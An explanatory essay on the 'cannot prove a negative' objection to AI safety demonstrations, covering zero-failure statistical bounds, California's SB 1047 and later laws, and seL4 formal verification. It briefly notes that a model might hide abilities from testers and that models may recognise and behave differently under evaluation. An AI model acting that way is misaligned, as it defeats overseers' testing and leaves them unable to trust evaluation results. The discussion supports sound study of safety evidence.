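# The "cannot prove a negative" objection to demonstrating AI safety

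## The objection and the reasoning behind it

Companies that build artificial intelligence test each new frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level available at the time) before release, and they publish the results as a reason to trust it. Some legislators and researchers want developers to go further and show that the model is safe. The "cannot prove a negative" objection is that safety means the absence of harm, nobody can prove an absence, and so it is unfair to demand something that no developer could supply.

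The objection is older than the current AI industry. In *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe*, Standage (2011), a business editor at The Economist, wrote that he had lost count of the people who wanted some technology "proven to do no harm". He compared the task to proving that there are no black swans. A search that finds none does not rule out that one exists, and the searcher can only look again in a different way. Politicians have since made equally absolute demands of AI companies. In October 2023 President Biden said that they must share test results that "prove they pose no national security or safety risk", as TIME reported, and a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, included a version of the demand. Biden's order was milder than his statement, telling a federal standards agency to write testing guidelines, after which companies would report their results.

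In its strongest form, the objection is that testing cannot prove a claim like "this model will never behave harmfully", because the claim covers every message anyone will ever type, every document the model will read, every tool somebody will connect to it, and uses that nobody has yet thought of. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) formalizes this claim: a program is safe if, for every input and every step of its run, no violation occurs. (Logicians call "for all" statements like this Π₁.) One bad input refutes the claim, but passing on a million inputs does not guarantee that the model will behave safely on the rest. Testing every input is impossible in practice, since a model that reads text in units from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs that are only a hundred units long.

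There is no general theoretical shortcut either. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an AI agent as a fixed language model coupled to a general computing device. It shows that, given a dangerous program, no general algorithm can predict whether an agent will run a program equivalent to it. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, the question can always be answered in principle, but it is PSPACE-complete, and no known method for solving such problems stays practical as they grow. The paper also shows that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe as a group.

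### What people conclude from it

People who accept all of this still draw three incompatible conclusions.

Some conclude that developers should not have to demonstrate safety. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (fast.ai, 2023) points out that nobody can ensure that a general-purpose device such as a computer or a pen will never cause harm. Requiring AI models to be impossible to misuse would therefore mean that people could use them only through narrow services that companies control. History gives this view some support, since requiring inventors to prove their inventions harmless would have stopped many useful ones. But the argument only applies to demands for a guarantee. Somebody who accepts it can still ask about specific hazards, such as whether a pen's ink is poisonous.

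Others conclude that nobody should release a system that can't be shown to be safe. The best-known short statement of this view is *Reframing the burden of proof* (Akash, 2023), a forum post aimed at people who test models for dangerous abilities. Akash observed that some of these testers worked as if they had to find evidence of danger, and as if a model was safe by default when they found none. Akash wanted developers to have to provide evidence of safety instead, which a government or government-approved body would review.

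The post gives three reasons. The possible losses, up to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, are far larger than what would be lost by getting a safe system some years later. Testers may miss the danger, because abilities may appear suddenly and a model might have incentives to hide them. And developers have more money, expertise and access than any outside auditor, so it makes sense for them to do the work, much as American law requires a drug company, not the regulator, to run the trials. Akash did not claim that such a regime was likely, and admitted that researchers could not yet say concretely what evidence would suffice.

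Critics focus on that admission. Nobody can currently prove that a large language model is safe, so a regulator who enforced the word "prove" literally would ban development, and anyone who wants a ban would do better to argue for one openly. A lax regulator might accept a very long document, or a proof of some narrow property that has little to do with the dangers. Critics also worry that strict rules delay careful companies while careless ones go ahead. But most of these criticisms apply more to the post's title, which refers to companies proving that models are safe, than to its text, which mostly calls for them to "proactively provide evidence".

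The phrase "burden of proof" combines the question of who must provide evidence, and who loses if it is inconclusive, with the question of how much evidence is enough. A criminal court puts the burden on the prosecution and sets the standard at proof beyond reasonable doubt. A civil court usually puts the burden on the party bringing the claim but sets a much lower standard. The impossibility of proving a negative bears on the standard, because it means no developer can reach certainty. It does not settle whether the developer or the public should bear the consequences when the evidence is weak.

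The remaining conclusion is that the demand should be for something weaker than proof. *Affirmative safety* (2024) keeps the burden on developers but asks for evidence, rather than certainty, that their activities hold certain risks below thresholds that a regulator sets. Safety cases take the same approach. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is "safe enough to deploy in a given way". In the discussion around Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, one participant accepts that developers should carry the burden, but expects that an emphasis on safety cases would simply lead them to write bad ones. This is a serious practical doubt about incentives, separate from the doubt about proving negatives.

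### What is wrong with the slogan

As a statement of logic, "you cannot prove a negative" is false, as the philosopher Steven Hales argued in *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005). The law of non-contradiction, that nothing is both true and false, is a negative statement, and logicians can derive it. Any claim can also be turned into a negative by double negation, so someone who proves that she exists also proves that she is not nonexistent. The slogan is itself a negative, so proving it would refute it.

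Ordinary mathematics has many proofs of negatives, some of them about infinitely many cases. For example, there is no largest whole number, because adding one to any whole number gives a larger one. When there are only a few cases, checking each one is enough. A person who has turned out every pocket of a coat has proved that the keys are not in its pockets.

Empirical claims are harder to settle. Hales argues that if unicorns had existed, there would be evidence in the fossil record, and since there is none, they never existed. The argument is valid, so a doubter has to attack a premise. Hales replies that a demand for proof of every premise never ends, and would rule out positive claims too. He makes the same point about the search for Bigfoot, where a believer can always suggest that the creature is behind the next stand of trees. No inductive argument, one that reasons from observed cases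 to others, gives certainty about anything, even that the sun will rise.

He is right about that, but his essay omits an asymmetry. One observation can establish that a model is able to write a working computer virus, but no number of observations can establish with certainty that it never will. The difficulty comes from making a claim about all cases and has little to do with the word "not". "The model always follows its safety rules" is a positive sentence, and observations can't prove it with certainty either.

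Programmers met this problem long before AI companies did. In *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a machine at his university that multiplied numbers 27 binary digits long. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at 2¹⁴ per second a complete test would take about 30,000 years. So even a finite list of cases can be too long to test in full, and a sample will miss whole classes of critical cases. He concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence".

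Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence, but people often leave out his condition that the mechanism is treated as a black box. Someone who studies the inside may be able to argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work as well. Hillel Wayne, a writer on software verification, describes the exceptions in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has few possible inputs, a programmer can test them all. If it has many, the programmer can sort them into classes, prove that a correct result for one member of a class means a correct result for all, and then test one from each. Wayne cautions that a proof of correctness shows only that the program meets its specification, which can be wrong or can assume something untrue, for example that no other program is writing to the same file.

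*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* explains that no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but an engineer can still prove a particular program safe. Engineers have done this for real software, and the paper recommends that they design any system containing an AI agent so that the proof exists before deployment. Nobody can yet make Dijkstra's argument from a program's internal structure for today's frontier models. Developers can read every number in the network, but nobody has found the reasoning that would extend a good result on some inputs to all the rest. Developers have only samples of the model's behaviour, so the useful question is how much they can infer from a clean sample.

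### When finding nothing is evidence

Whether a fruitless search is evidence of absence depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find. The maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which Standage's essay repeats, is therefore a poor guide. Someone who opens the fridge and sees no milk has excellent evidence that there is none, because a bottle would have been hard to miss, but someone who glances through the kitchen window at the closed fridge has no evidence either way. Hales's unicorn argument depends on the premise that unicorns would have left fossils, and a claim based on a search for Bigfoot depends on how well the searchers covered the forest.

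For repeated tests the idea takes an exact form. Suppose that a system fails on a proportion p of occasions. A single test passes with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, all n of them pass with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

This is the likelihood of a null result, meaning a test that found no sign of the harm it was designed to detect. With 300 tests, it is as follows.

| True failure rate | Chance that all 300 tests pass | Failures in a million uses |
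|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 10,000 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 100 |

Someone might think it equally likely that the system never fails and that it fails 1% of the time. After 300 passes, she should put the probability of the 1% failure rate at just under 5%, so the clean run is good evidence of absence. If she were instead considering a failure rate of 0.01%, the same 300 passes would lower its probability only from 50% to 49%, because 300 tests would almost certainly miss a failure that rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about safety tests of AI models, where clean results become less informative as the harm becomes rarer.

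Researchers can make this mistake even when they have set the failure rate themselves. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports an experiment in which tool failures occurred at random, at rates fixed in advance. In the 90 groups of trials at the three rarest rates, the first analysis found no failures because there were too few trials. On a summary curve, this looked just like an effect that had fallen to zero. The paper's remedy is to count the actual failures at each rate before trusting the curve.

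### The zero-failure bound

One can turn the calculation round and ask which failure rates a clean run leaves standing. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand did this for doctors in 1983, in an article with the title "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". The derivation, as Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, set it out for surgeons, takes a few lines. Decide to reject any rate that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives then satisfies

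(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, the "rule of three". This is the zero-failure bound, the highest failure rate compatible, at a stated confidence, with a run of tests that had no failures. The approximation is good even for small samples. With 20 tests it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

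If 300 independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1% (more precisely, 0.99%). A service used a million times a day could fail 10,000 times daily and still have about a one in twenty chance of passing that test. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being under 1%.

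The bound can make a good record much less reassuring. Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gall bladder operations, none of which had reported a major vascular injury leading to the loss of a limb or death. The true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 for the largest series and 12 in 100 for the smallest. They called it premature or even irresponsible to declare a technique the "method of choice" based on one such study.

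Statisticians have also criticised the bound as too crude. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) takes an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An established contrast agent, given to patients before an X-ray, causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 people, and a new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk, which anyone who knew about contrast agents would find implausible. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior centred on the old agent's risk and update it on the 167 patients, which lowers the 95% limit to 0.11%.

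They also criticise caution itself, because a pessimistic estimate of a test's errors can make a patient's outlook seem better than it is. A screening programme for newborns had produced about 13,000 correct negative results when it returned its first positive, for the daughter of one of the paper's authors. With the rule-of-three figure for the false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. With an estimate that used what experts knew about the test, it was 5.3%.

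The criticism is sound when an older agent provides a basis for the prior estimate. For a new kind of system, the prior estimate is itself in dispute, and Winkler and colleagues show that supposedly neutral priors give widely different answers when no events have been observed. The rule of three at least lets both sides see what the tests alone contributed.

### What the bound assumes

The arithmetic is only as reliable as the four assumptions it makes about the tests. The person who emptied her coat pockets to look for her keys relied on similar assumptions, namely that she would recognize the keys and that nobody put them back in a pocket afterwards.

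The tests must be independent. If the 300 tests are 30 questions in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of a question always pass or fail together, the tester effectively has 30 tests, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. AI developers often report repeated attempts at a single task. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against counting these as independent trials, and argues that a count supports a finite claim only alongside its sampling rule, the targeted behaviour and the tolerated error.

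The tests must also sample real use. A failure rate measured on questions that engineers wrote applies to questions of that kind. Ordinary users may ask other things, and an attacker certainly will, because an attacker looks for an input that fails and then repeats it. A failure rate of one in a million random inputs is therefore little reassurance if a determined person can find the input that fails. Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If this changes how a model behaves, the tests sample behaviour that users never see.

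The system must also stay the same. Developers retrain models, rewrite their instructions and connect them to new tools, and after each change the old tests were done on a system that is no longer in use. Some of the evidence may well still apply, but somebody has to argue that it does.

Finally, the tester must be able to recognise a failure. If the people or programs that grade the answers catch only half of the failures, the bound doubles, to 2% after 300 clean tests. If they cannot recognise a particular kind of harm at all, such as a subtle flaw in code that does damage a year later, no number of tests can put a bound on how often it occurs.

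The last assumption becomes harder to meet as the number of failure modes grows. A failure mode is a particular way in which a system can go wrong and cause harm, and a tester who calculates separate 95% bounds for a hundred of them runs a 5% risk of error on each. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) considers many rare events, none of which has appeared in the sample, and argues for procedures that allow for their number. Such procedures cannot account for a failure mode that the tests would not have detected and that nobody listed. A count of clean tests cannot show whether the list is complete, meaning that it includes every failure mode that matters.

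### Bounded, probabilistic and conditional claims

What a developer can offer in place of proof takes three forms, which often occur together.

A bounded claim is a claim that a harm is rarer than a stated rate, or smaller than a stated size, rather than absent. In the United States and the European Union, for example, a "gluten-free" label on a packet of biscuits means that the food contains less than 20 parts of gluten per million, a limit that a laboratory can check. For AI, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, propose restating "the model cannot do this" as "the model's success rate is below this threshold", and then asking whether there were enough trials to support that claim. They report that several widely cited negative findings had too few trials.

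A probabilistic claim attaches a probability to an outcome or a conclusion, such as a 10% chance of rain tomorrow. Neither a dry day nor a wet one refutes that forecast, so the only way to judge the forecaster is to collect many days with the same forecast and see whether it rained on about a tenth of them. This method works well for weather but poorly for catastrophes, because even one catastrophe is unacceptable and there are never enough cases to check.

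A conditional claim applies only under stated assumptions, such as a given use, operator or environment. For example, a carton that spoils after being left in the sun does not disprove the claim "This milk is good until Thursday if you keep it in the fridge." The buyer also learns from the condition how to store the milk.

The zero-failure bound gives a rate at a stated confidence, provided that four assumptions hold, but people drop the assumptions when they repeat the number. This omission explains an apparent contradiction in the literature on AI testing. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) holds that evaluations can set lower limits on what a model can do but never upper ones, while Bukkapatnam and Karuturi supply formulas for an upper limit. Both can be right, because the formulas limit a model's success rate only under the prompts, tools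 and number of attempts that the testers used. The same model might do more for someone with better prompts, so the upper limit depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do.

A mathematical proof of safety is also conditional. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* lists four conditions under which such a proof guarantees anything about a deployed system, including that the proof checker is sound and that the formal description matches the system. The paper notes that in security nobody can take this match for granted, because an adversary will deliberately test it on the deployed system.

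## California's SB 1047 and the demand to exclude hazardous capabilities

SB 1047 put the demand for evidence of safety into legal text, so it shows whether the objection applies to what legislators write. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024 as the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly ten times as many as any existing model had used, and models with similar performance. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the last one on 29 September 2024.

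Opponents argued throughout that the bill demanded the impossible. This was partly right in March, but legislators weakened the bill's standard of proof several times, and by August the objection was mostly wrong.

| Version (2024) | Operative words | What the developer had to show |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | "reasonably exclude the possibility" | For a "positive safety determination": the model neither has a hazardous capability nor comes close to one, even after other people modify it |
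| 16 April | The same | The same, but only to claim an optional exemption |
| 5 June | "reasonable assurance" | The same exemption, but with less than "full certainty or practical certainty" |
| 18 June, committee amendments | "reasonable assurance" | Its safety protocol will keep it from producing a model that poses an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm |
| Final text, passed 28–29 August | "reasonable care" | It took reasonable care to avoid producing such a model |

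### Judging a model before it exists

Even the first version did not require a developer to show that its model was harmless. The requirement concerned a "hazardous capability", meaning an ability that would make any of these significantly easier to cause: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same amount of damage by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human; or other threats of comparable severity.

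Before training a model, a developer had to work out whether it could make a positive safety determination. This required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for a reasonable safety margin and for changes that people might make to the model after training. The developer then had to certify the basis for its conclusion to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury.

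This standard is hard to interpret. "Exclude the possibility" seems to require proof of a negative, but "reasonably" weakens that requirement. The margin makes it stricter, because the developer would have had to show that the model was well short of the dangerous ability. The bill never became law, so no court has had to decide what the phrase required.

The Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, objected in an 11 March letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee that developers had to make the determination before training, "before the capabilities of a model are even truly knowable". It called this "effectively impossible".

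The letter was right about timing. A developer can't test a model before training it, and can only forecast its abilities from those of smaller models. This difficulty has little to do with proving a negative, since it would be just as hard to establish in advance that a model *will* be able to design a weapon.

The bill let a developer avoid this problem and make the determination if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a smaller model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or than a model that already had a determination. As *Thoughts on SB 1047* points out, only organisations training the most powerful models would then have needed to make their case without such a comparison. But the bill's supporters worried most about those organisations. No existing model had reached the bill's computing threshold, so the first models to do so would probably have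 outperformed everything available for comparison.

The letter wrongly predicted that the provision would bring the development of covered models "to a halt". A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model if it first protected the model against theft and misuse, ensured it could shut the model down, followed official guidance and wrote a safety protocol. After training, it had to test the model and see whether it could then make the determination. If it still could not, it could release the model with safeguards, unless an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* therefore describes the determination as an escape clause, and the default as securing the model during training and demonstrating safety afterwards.

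The objection has more force against this default route, which the letter hardly discusses. The developer's protocol had to name specific tests and the results that would be "sufficient to reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. A developer would have had to decide before training how good those results had to be, though the field had no agreed answer. Even Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which defends the bill, accepts that a frontier model's abilities are hard to bring out fully and that industry practice for doing so was still developing.

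The bill made some allowance for this. A determination was unreasonable if the developer had ignored "reasonably foreseeable" risks or weaknesses in its tests that made its conclusion wrong. These were foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, the US AI Safety Institute or a similar body had identified them by the time of release. The bill also told the new agency to draft model jury instructions that took into account how accurately a developer had measured risks, as far as was reasonably possible "given the state of the art".

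The Chamber of Progress claimed that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones". This is close to the opposite of what the bill required for the determination, because a failure mode that nobody had yet identified would not have made a developer's determination unreasonable. The claim is somewhat more accurate about the separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, because that ban did not mention foreseeability.

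The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzes the 20 March version of the bill. According to the analysis, a developer that made a good-faith error in its determination would still comply if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other requirements.

### Answering for other people's changes

The first version also required developers to consider fine-tuning by others, which means training the model further on new data. A hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, from a group whose members include IBM and Meta, argued that the requirement would be "nearly impossible to meet" because fine-tuning "could introduce almost anything to the model".

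The requirement made sense because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but somebody who downloads or steals a model can train the refusals away. Brookings cites an estimate that determined people could do this to leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that tested only the version with refusals would learn little about the model an attacker would use.

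Removing refusals is a small change, but others are much larger. Someone with enough data and computing power could teach a model abilities that its developer never gave it, and the February text set no limit on how much further training the developer had to allow for. This is the strongest objection to the first version, which required developers to support a claim about every model that someone else might make from theirs, when supporting a claim about one model is already hard.

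The definition reduced the difficulty by counting an ability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". If the same experts could get the same result by fine-tuning a smaller model, the ability did not count. But a developer relying on this condition would have needed evidence about the smaller models too.

In the 5 June version, a model stopped counting as a derivative of the original once someone fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original. Committee amendments later that month replaced this with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, above which responsibility passed to whoever did the fine-tuning.

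*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis accompanying those amendments, doubted that developers could guarantee safety even within that limit. It cited leaked figures, which it admitted might be unreliable, showing that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the small units of text that models read. According to OpenAI's guidance, fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one part in 65 million of the original training data, whereas the bill held developers responsible for fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third as much computing power as the original training. The committee's remedy was to let the new agency adjust the thresholds from 2027, as evidence accumulated.

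### From excluding a capability to limiting a risk

On 16 April, legislators made the determination optional by changing "shall determine" to "may determine", and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". The standard was still to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability.

By 5 June they had replaced this phrase with "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to one. American nuclear law uses the same term. The bill did not specify how much assurance was reasonable, but it stated that the term "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". After this change, reading the bill as a demand for proof contradicted its text.

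The exemption still had a timing problem. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, the California Chamber of Commerce described a "perpetual catch-22" in which developers had to train a model to find out whether it qualified, but could not train it until they had found out. The Chamber was right that developers had to train a model to find out, but it misread the bill, which had always allowed them to train without the determination, as long as they took the required precautions.

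The committee accepted that the assessment made little sense before a model existed. It also argued that a bill based on the idea that all very large models are risky should not fully exempt some of them. It therefore removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to write a safety protocol and assess the model's risks. The AI Alliance had asked for an exemption that developers could realistically obtain.

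More importantly for the objection, the committee also replaced the language about hazardous capabilities with language about the risk of a "critical harm", which covered much the same disasters. A protocol now had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling such a harm.

Suppose that a model can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen more infectious, but its developer runs it only on secure servers, screens requests and bans suspicious users. The model has a dangerous ability, and whether it poses an unreasonable risk depends on how well those protections work and how much the ability would help someone with harmful intentions. Under the new wording, a developer could admit that the model had the ability and argue that the remaining risk was acceptable, instead of having to prove that the model lacked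 such abilities.

Opponents still raised the old objection. According to Brookings, they commonly said that developers would have to "prove", "guarantee" or "certify" that no possible use of a model would cause a catastrophe. A group of Caltech researchers called this "virtually impossible". Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, said the bill would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs" by making them "predict every possible use of their model".

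Brookings agrees that nobody could meet such a demand, but replies that the bill did not make it. When the Caltech letter appeared, the bill already required only reasonable assurance and stated that this did not mean certainty. Li's description is also inaccurate. The bill concerned a short list of extreme harms, and by then it applied only to developers who spent more than $100 million training a model or did very extensive fine-tuning of one. The Assembly committee called the requirements "not onerous" and said the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do.

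Some participants in the debate did want something closer to proof. The committee's analysis quotes the principles of TechEquity, an advocacy group, which state that developers must bear the burden of proof "to demonstrate that their tools do not create harm". People who read statements like this, or heard that developers would have to certify their claims under penalty of perjury, might well have thought that the bill required a guarantee. But an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have been perjury, which in California requires a person to state something she knows to be false.

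A narrower version of the objection remained sound all summer. The committee's text still required developers to identify specific tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance", and nobody knew which tests those were. Because research can improve the science, this gap in knowledge is a reason to write the standard flexibly or delay it, but it does not show that the demand is impossible in principle.

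### Reasonable care

In August, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The final text required the developer's protocol to set out how the developer would take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Assurance describes how confident a developer is entitled to be about an outcome, while care describes what the developer did. A driver who kept to the speed limit and watched the road has taken reasonable care even if a child runs out in front of the car. Reasonable care was also already a familiar standard, since California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill".

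The final text listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks

None of these requires the developer to show that a harm is absent. The comparison with other developers is weak if every company uses the same inadequate test, since each can point out that its rivals do no better. But the bill described the considerations as "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could have found that the whole industry was careless.

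The burden of proof also shifted to the state attorney general, who would have enforced the law by suing and so would normally have had to prove a violation. The attorney general could have sought civil penalties for an unsafe model only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would still have had to publish their protocols, hire auditors every year and send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance, but they would not have had to persuade an official that a model was safe before releasing it.

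One strict rule survived, which barred developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The rule did not mention care, so a developer who had taken every sensible precaution might still have broken it if a court later decided that the risk had been unreasonable. This is a fair worry about liability, but the rule did not require anyone to exclude every possibility of harm.

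Claims that developers would have to "prove" safety misdescribed the bill, but Brookings thinks they probably helped to remove its reasonable assurance standard. It expects that the final version, which required reasonable care instead, would have been less rigorous about safety but more legally certain, because courts have had centuries of practice with that standard. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi, who supported the bill, also concluded that the late compromises had somewhat weakened its protections, but still called it the best "light-touch bill" anyone was likely to get.

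By the time the bill reached the governor, OpenAI, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, all critics of the bill, had registered lobbyists to work on it (Ghaffary, 2024). In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He did not base the veto on the impossibility of proving safety.

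### What later laws require developers to claim

California's next bill, SB 53, avoided the dispute by requiring disclosure instead. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and summarise the results when they release a new frontier model, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. The law does not ban releasing a model on the grounds that it is too dangerous.

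The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that made it similar to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, calls for a more explicit safety claim. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it must decide in advance what level of severe risk is acceptable, include a safety margin, and, before releasing a model, justify their conclusion that its risks are acceptable.

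## The seL4 kernel and what a mathematical proof of absence covers

Engineers have proved mathematically that an operating-system kernel called seL4 is free of whole classes of fault. Whether anyone could do the same for an AI system depends on what the engineers proved and what they had to assume. No version of SB 1047 required a mathematical proof of safety, and neither do the laws that followed it.

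A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every other program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which means its designers moved as much as they could out of it, including most of the software that controls devices. It has 8,700 lines of C code and 600 of assembly, a language close to the processor's own instructions. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the C code always follows a written specification. This is equivalent to the negative claim that no sequence of events, however long, makes the code do something the specification forbids.

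### From specification to proof

The specification describes what each operation does but not how. For example, it allows the kernel to run any ready task next, or none. A second, more detailed specification requires the kernel to choose by searching a set of queues in order of priority, and the C code implements that search.

A proof can only be about mathematical objects, so the team also needed a model of the C code. They defined exactly what each kind of C statement does to the computer's memory, and the programmers avoided features of C that would have complicated the reasoning. In the model, programs running on top of the kernel can do anything to the memory they can reach, so the proof, unlike a zero-failure bound, covers every request an attacker's program could make.

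The team proved that if the C code and the specification are in corresponding states and the code takes a step, the specification allows a step that leaves the two in corresponding states again. If they start in corresponding states, they therefore still correspond after any number of steps. The team proved this first for the two specifications and then for the detailed specification and the C code. Together, the two results link the code to the original specification.

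Most of the effort went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts that stay true through every kernel operation. One is that each reference in the kernel's memory points to an object of the expected type. The proof is 200,000 lines long, too long for anyone to check reliably by eye. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, therefore used Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

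If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and an attacker cannot take it over by sending it more data than it has reserved room for (a buffer overflow). Student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the team began checking it in earnest, and the verification found another 144.

The seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years to design and write, and its proof took about 20. Of those 20, 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into research and reusable tools. Klein and colleagues expected that a similar project would need only eight person-years in total. But a proof applies to one version of a program, and one change that affected less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to verify again. An AI company that updates its models every few months would need a method that takes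 much less work.

### What the proof assumed

In 2009 the team proved the theorem under the assumption that the hardware was correct, along with the assembly code, the 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel, and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions. Klein and colleagues accept a cynic's complaint that the proof shows only that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third of the size of the code and much simpler to reason about, and that the code is free of whole classes of bug.

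The team later removed some of these assumptions. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a proof that the kernel's machine instructions correctly implement the C code. Where that proof applies, nobody has to trust the compiler.

According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use, while small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. The project is reporting on its own product, and it counts only departures from the specification as defects. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if the proof works as claimed.

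Timing leaks show how serious a gap in the assumptions can be. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and takes much longer to fetch other data. A spying program can fill the cache with its own data, wait while another program runs, and then time how quickly it can read its data back. Slow reads reveal which parts of the cache the other program used. If that depended on a secret key, the spy may be able to work out the key without reading the other program's memory.

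In January 2018 researchers disclosed two attacks of this kind, Meltdown and Spectre, which affected a large share of the world's processors. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory on vulnerable chips. The chip ran some instructions before checking whether the program had permission, and the results left traces in the cache even after the chip discarded them.

A kernel can match its specification on such a chip and still leak secrets, because the specification describes what each operation does to memory, not how long it takes. The seL4 team later proved a confidentiality property too, but the model used in that proof has no caches, so the proof covers leaks through memory but not through timing. Nobody found a mistake in the mathematics of either proof. Engineers can add known leaks to the model but not ones that nobody has thought of, so a proof does not remove the problem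 of completeness.

### Undecidable in general, provable in particular

In 1953, Henry Rice published a theorem showing that no method can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written, and some programs have it while others lack it. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, though it may seem to rule out proofs about AI.

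Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever erase the disk. For any harmless program, we could write a new one that runs it and then erases the disk. The new program would erase the disk exactly when the harmless one finishes, so the checker could tell whether any harmless program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this, so no such checker can exist.

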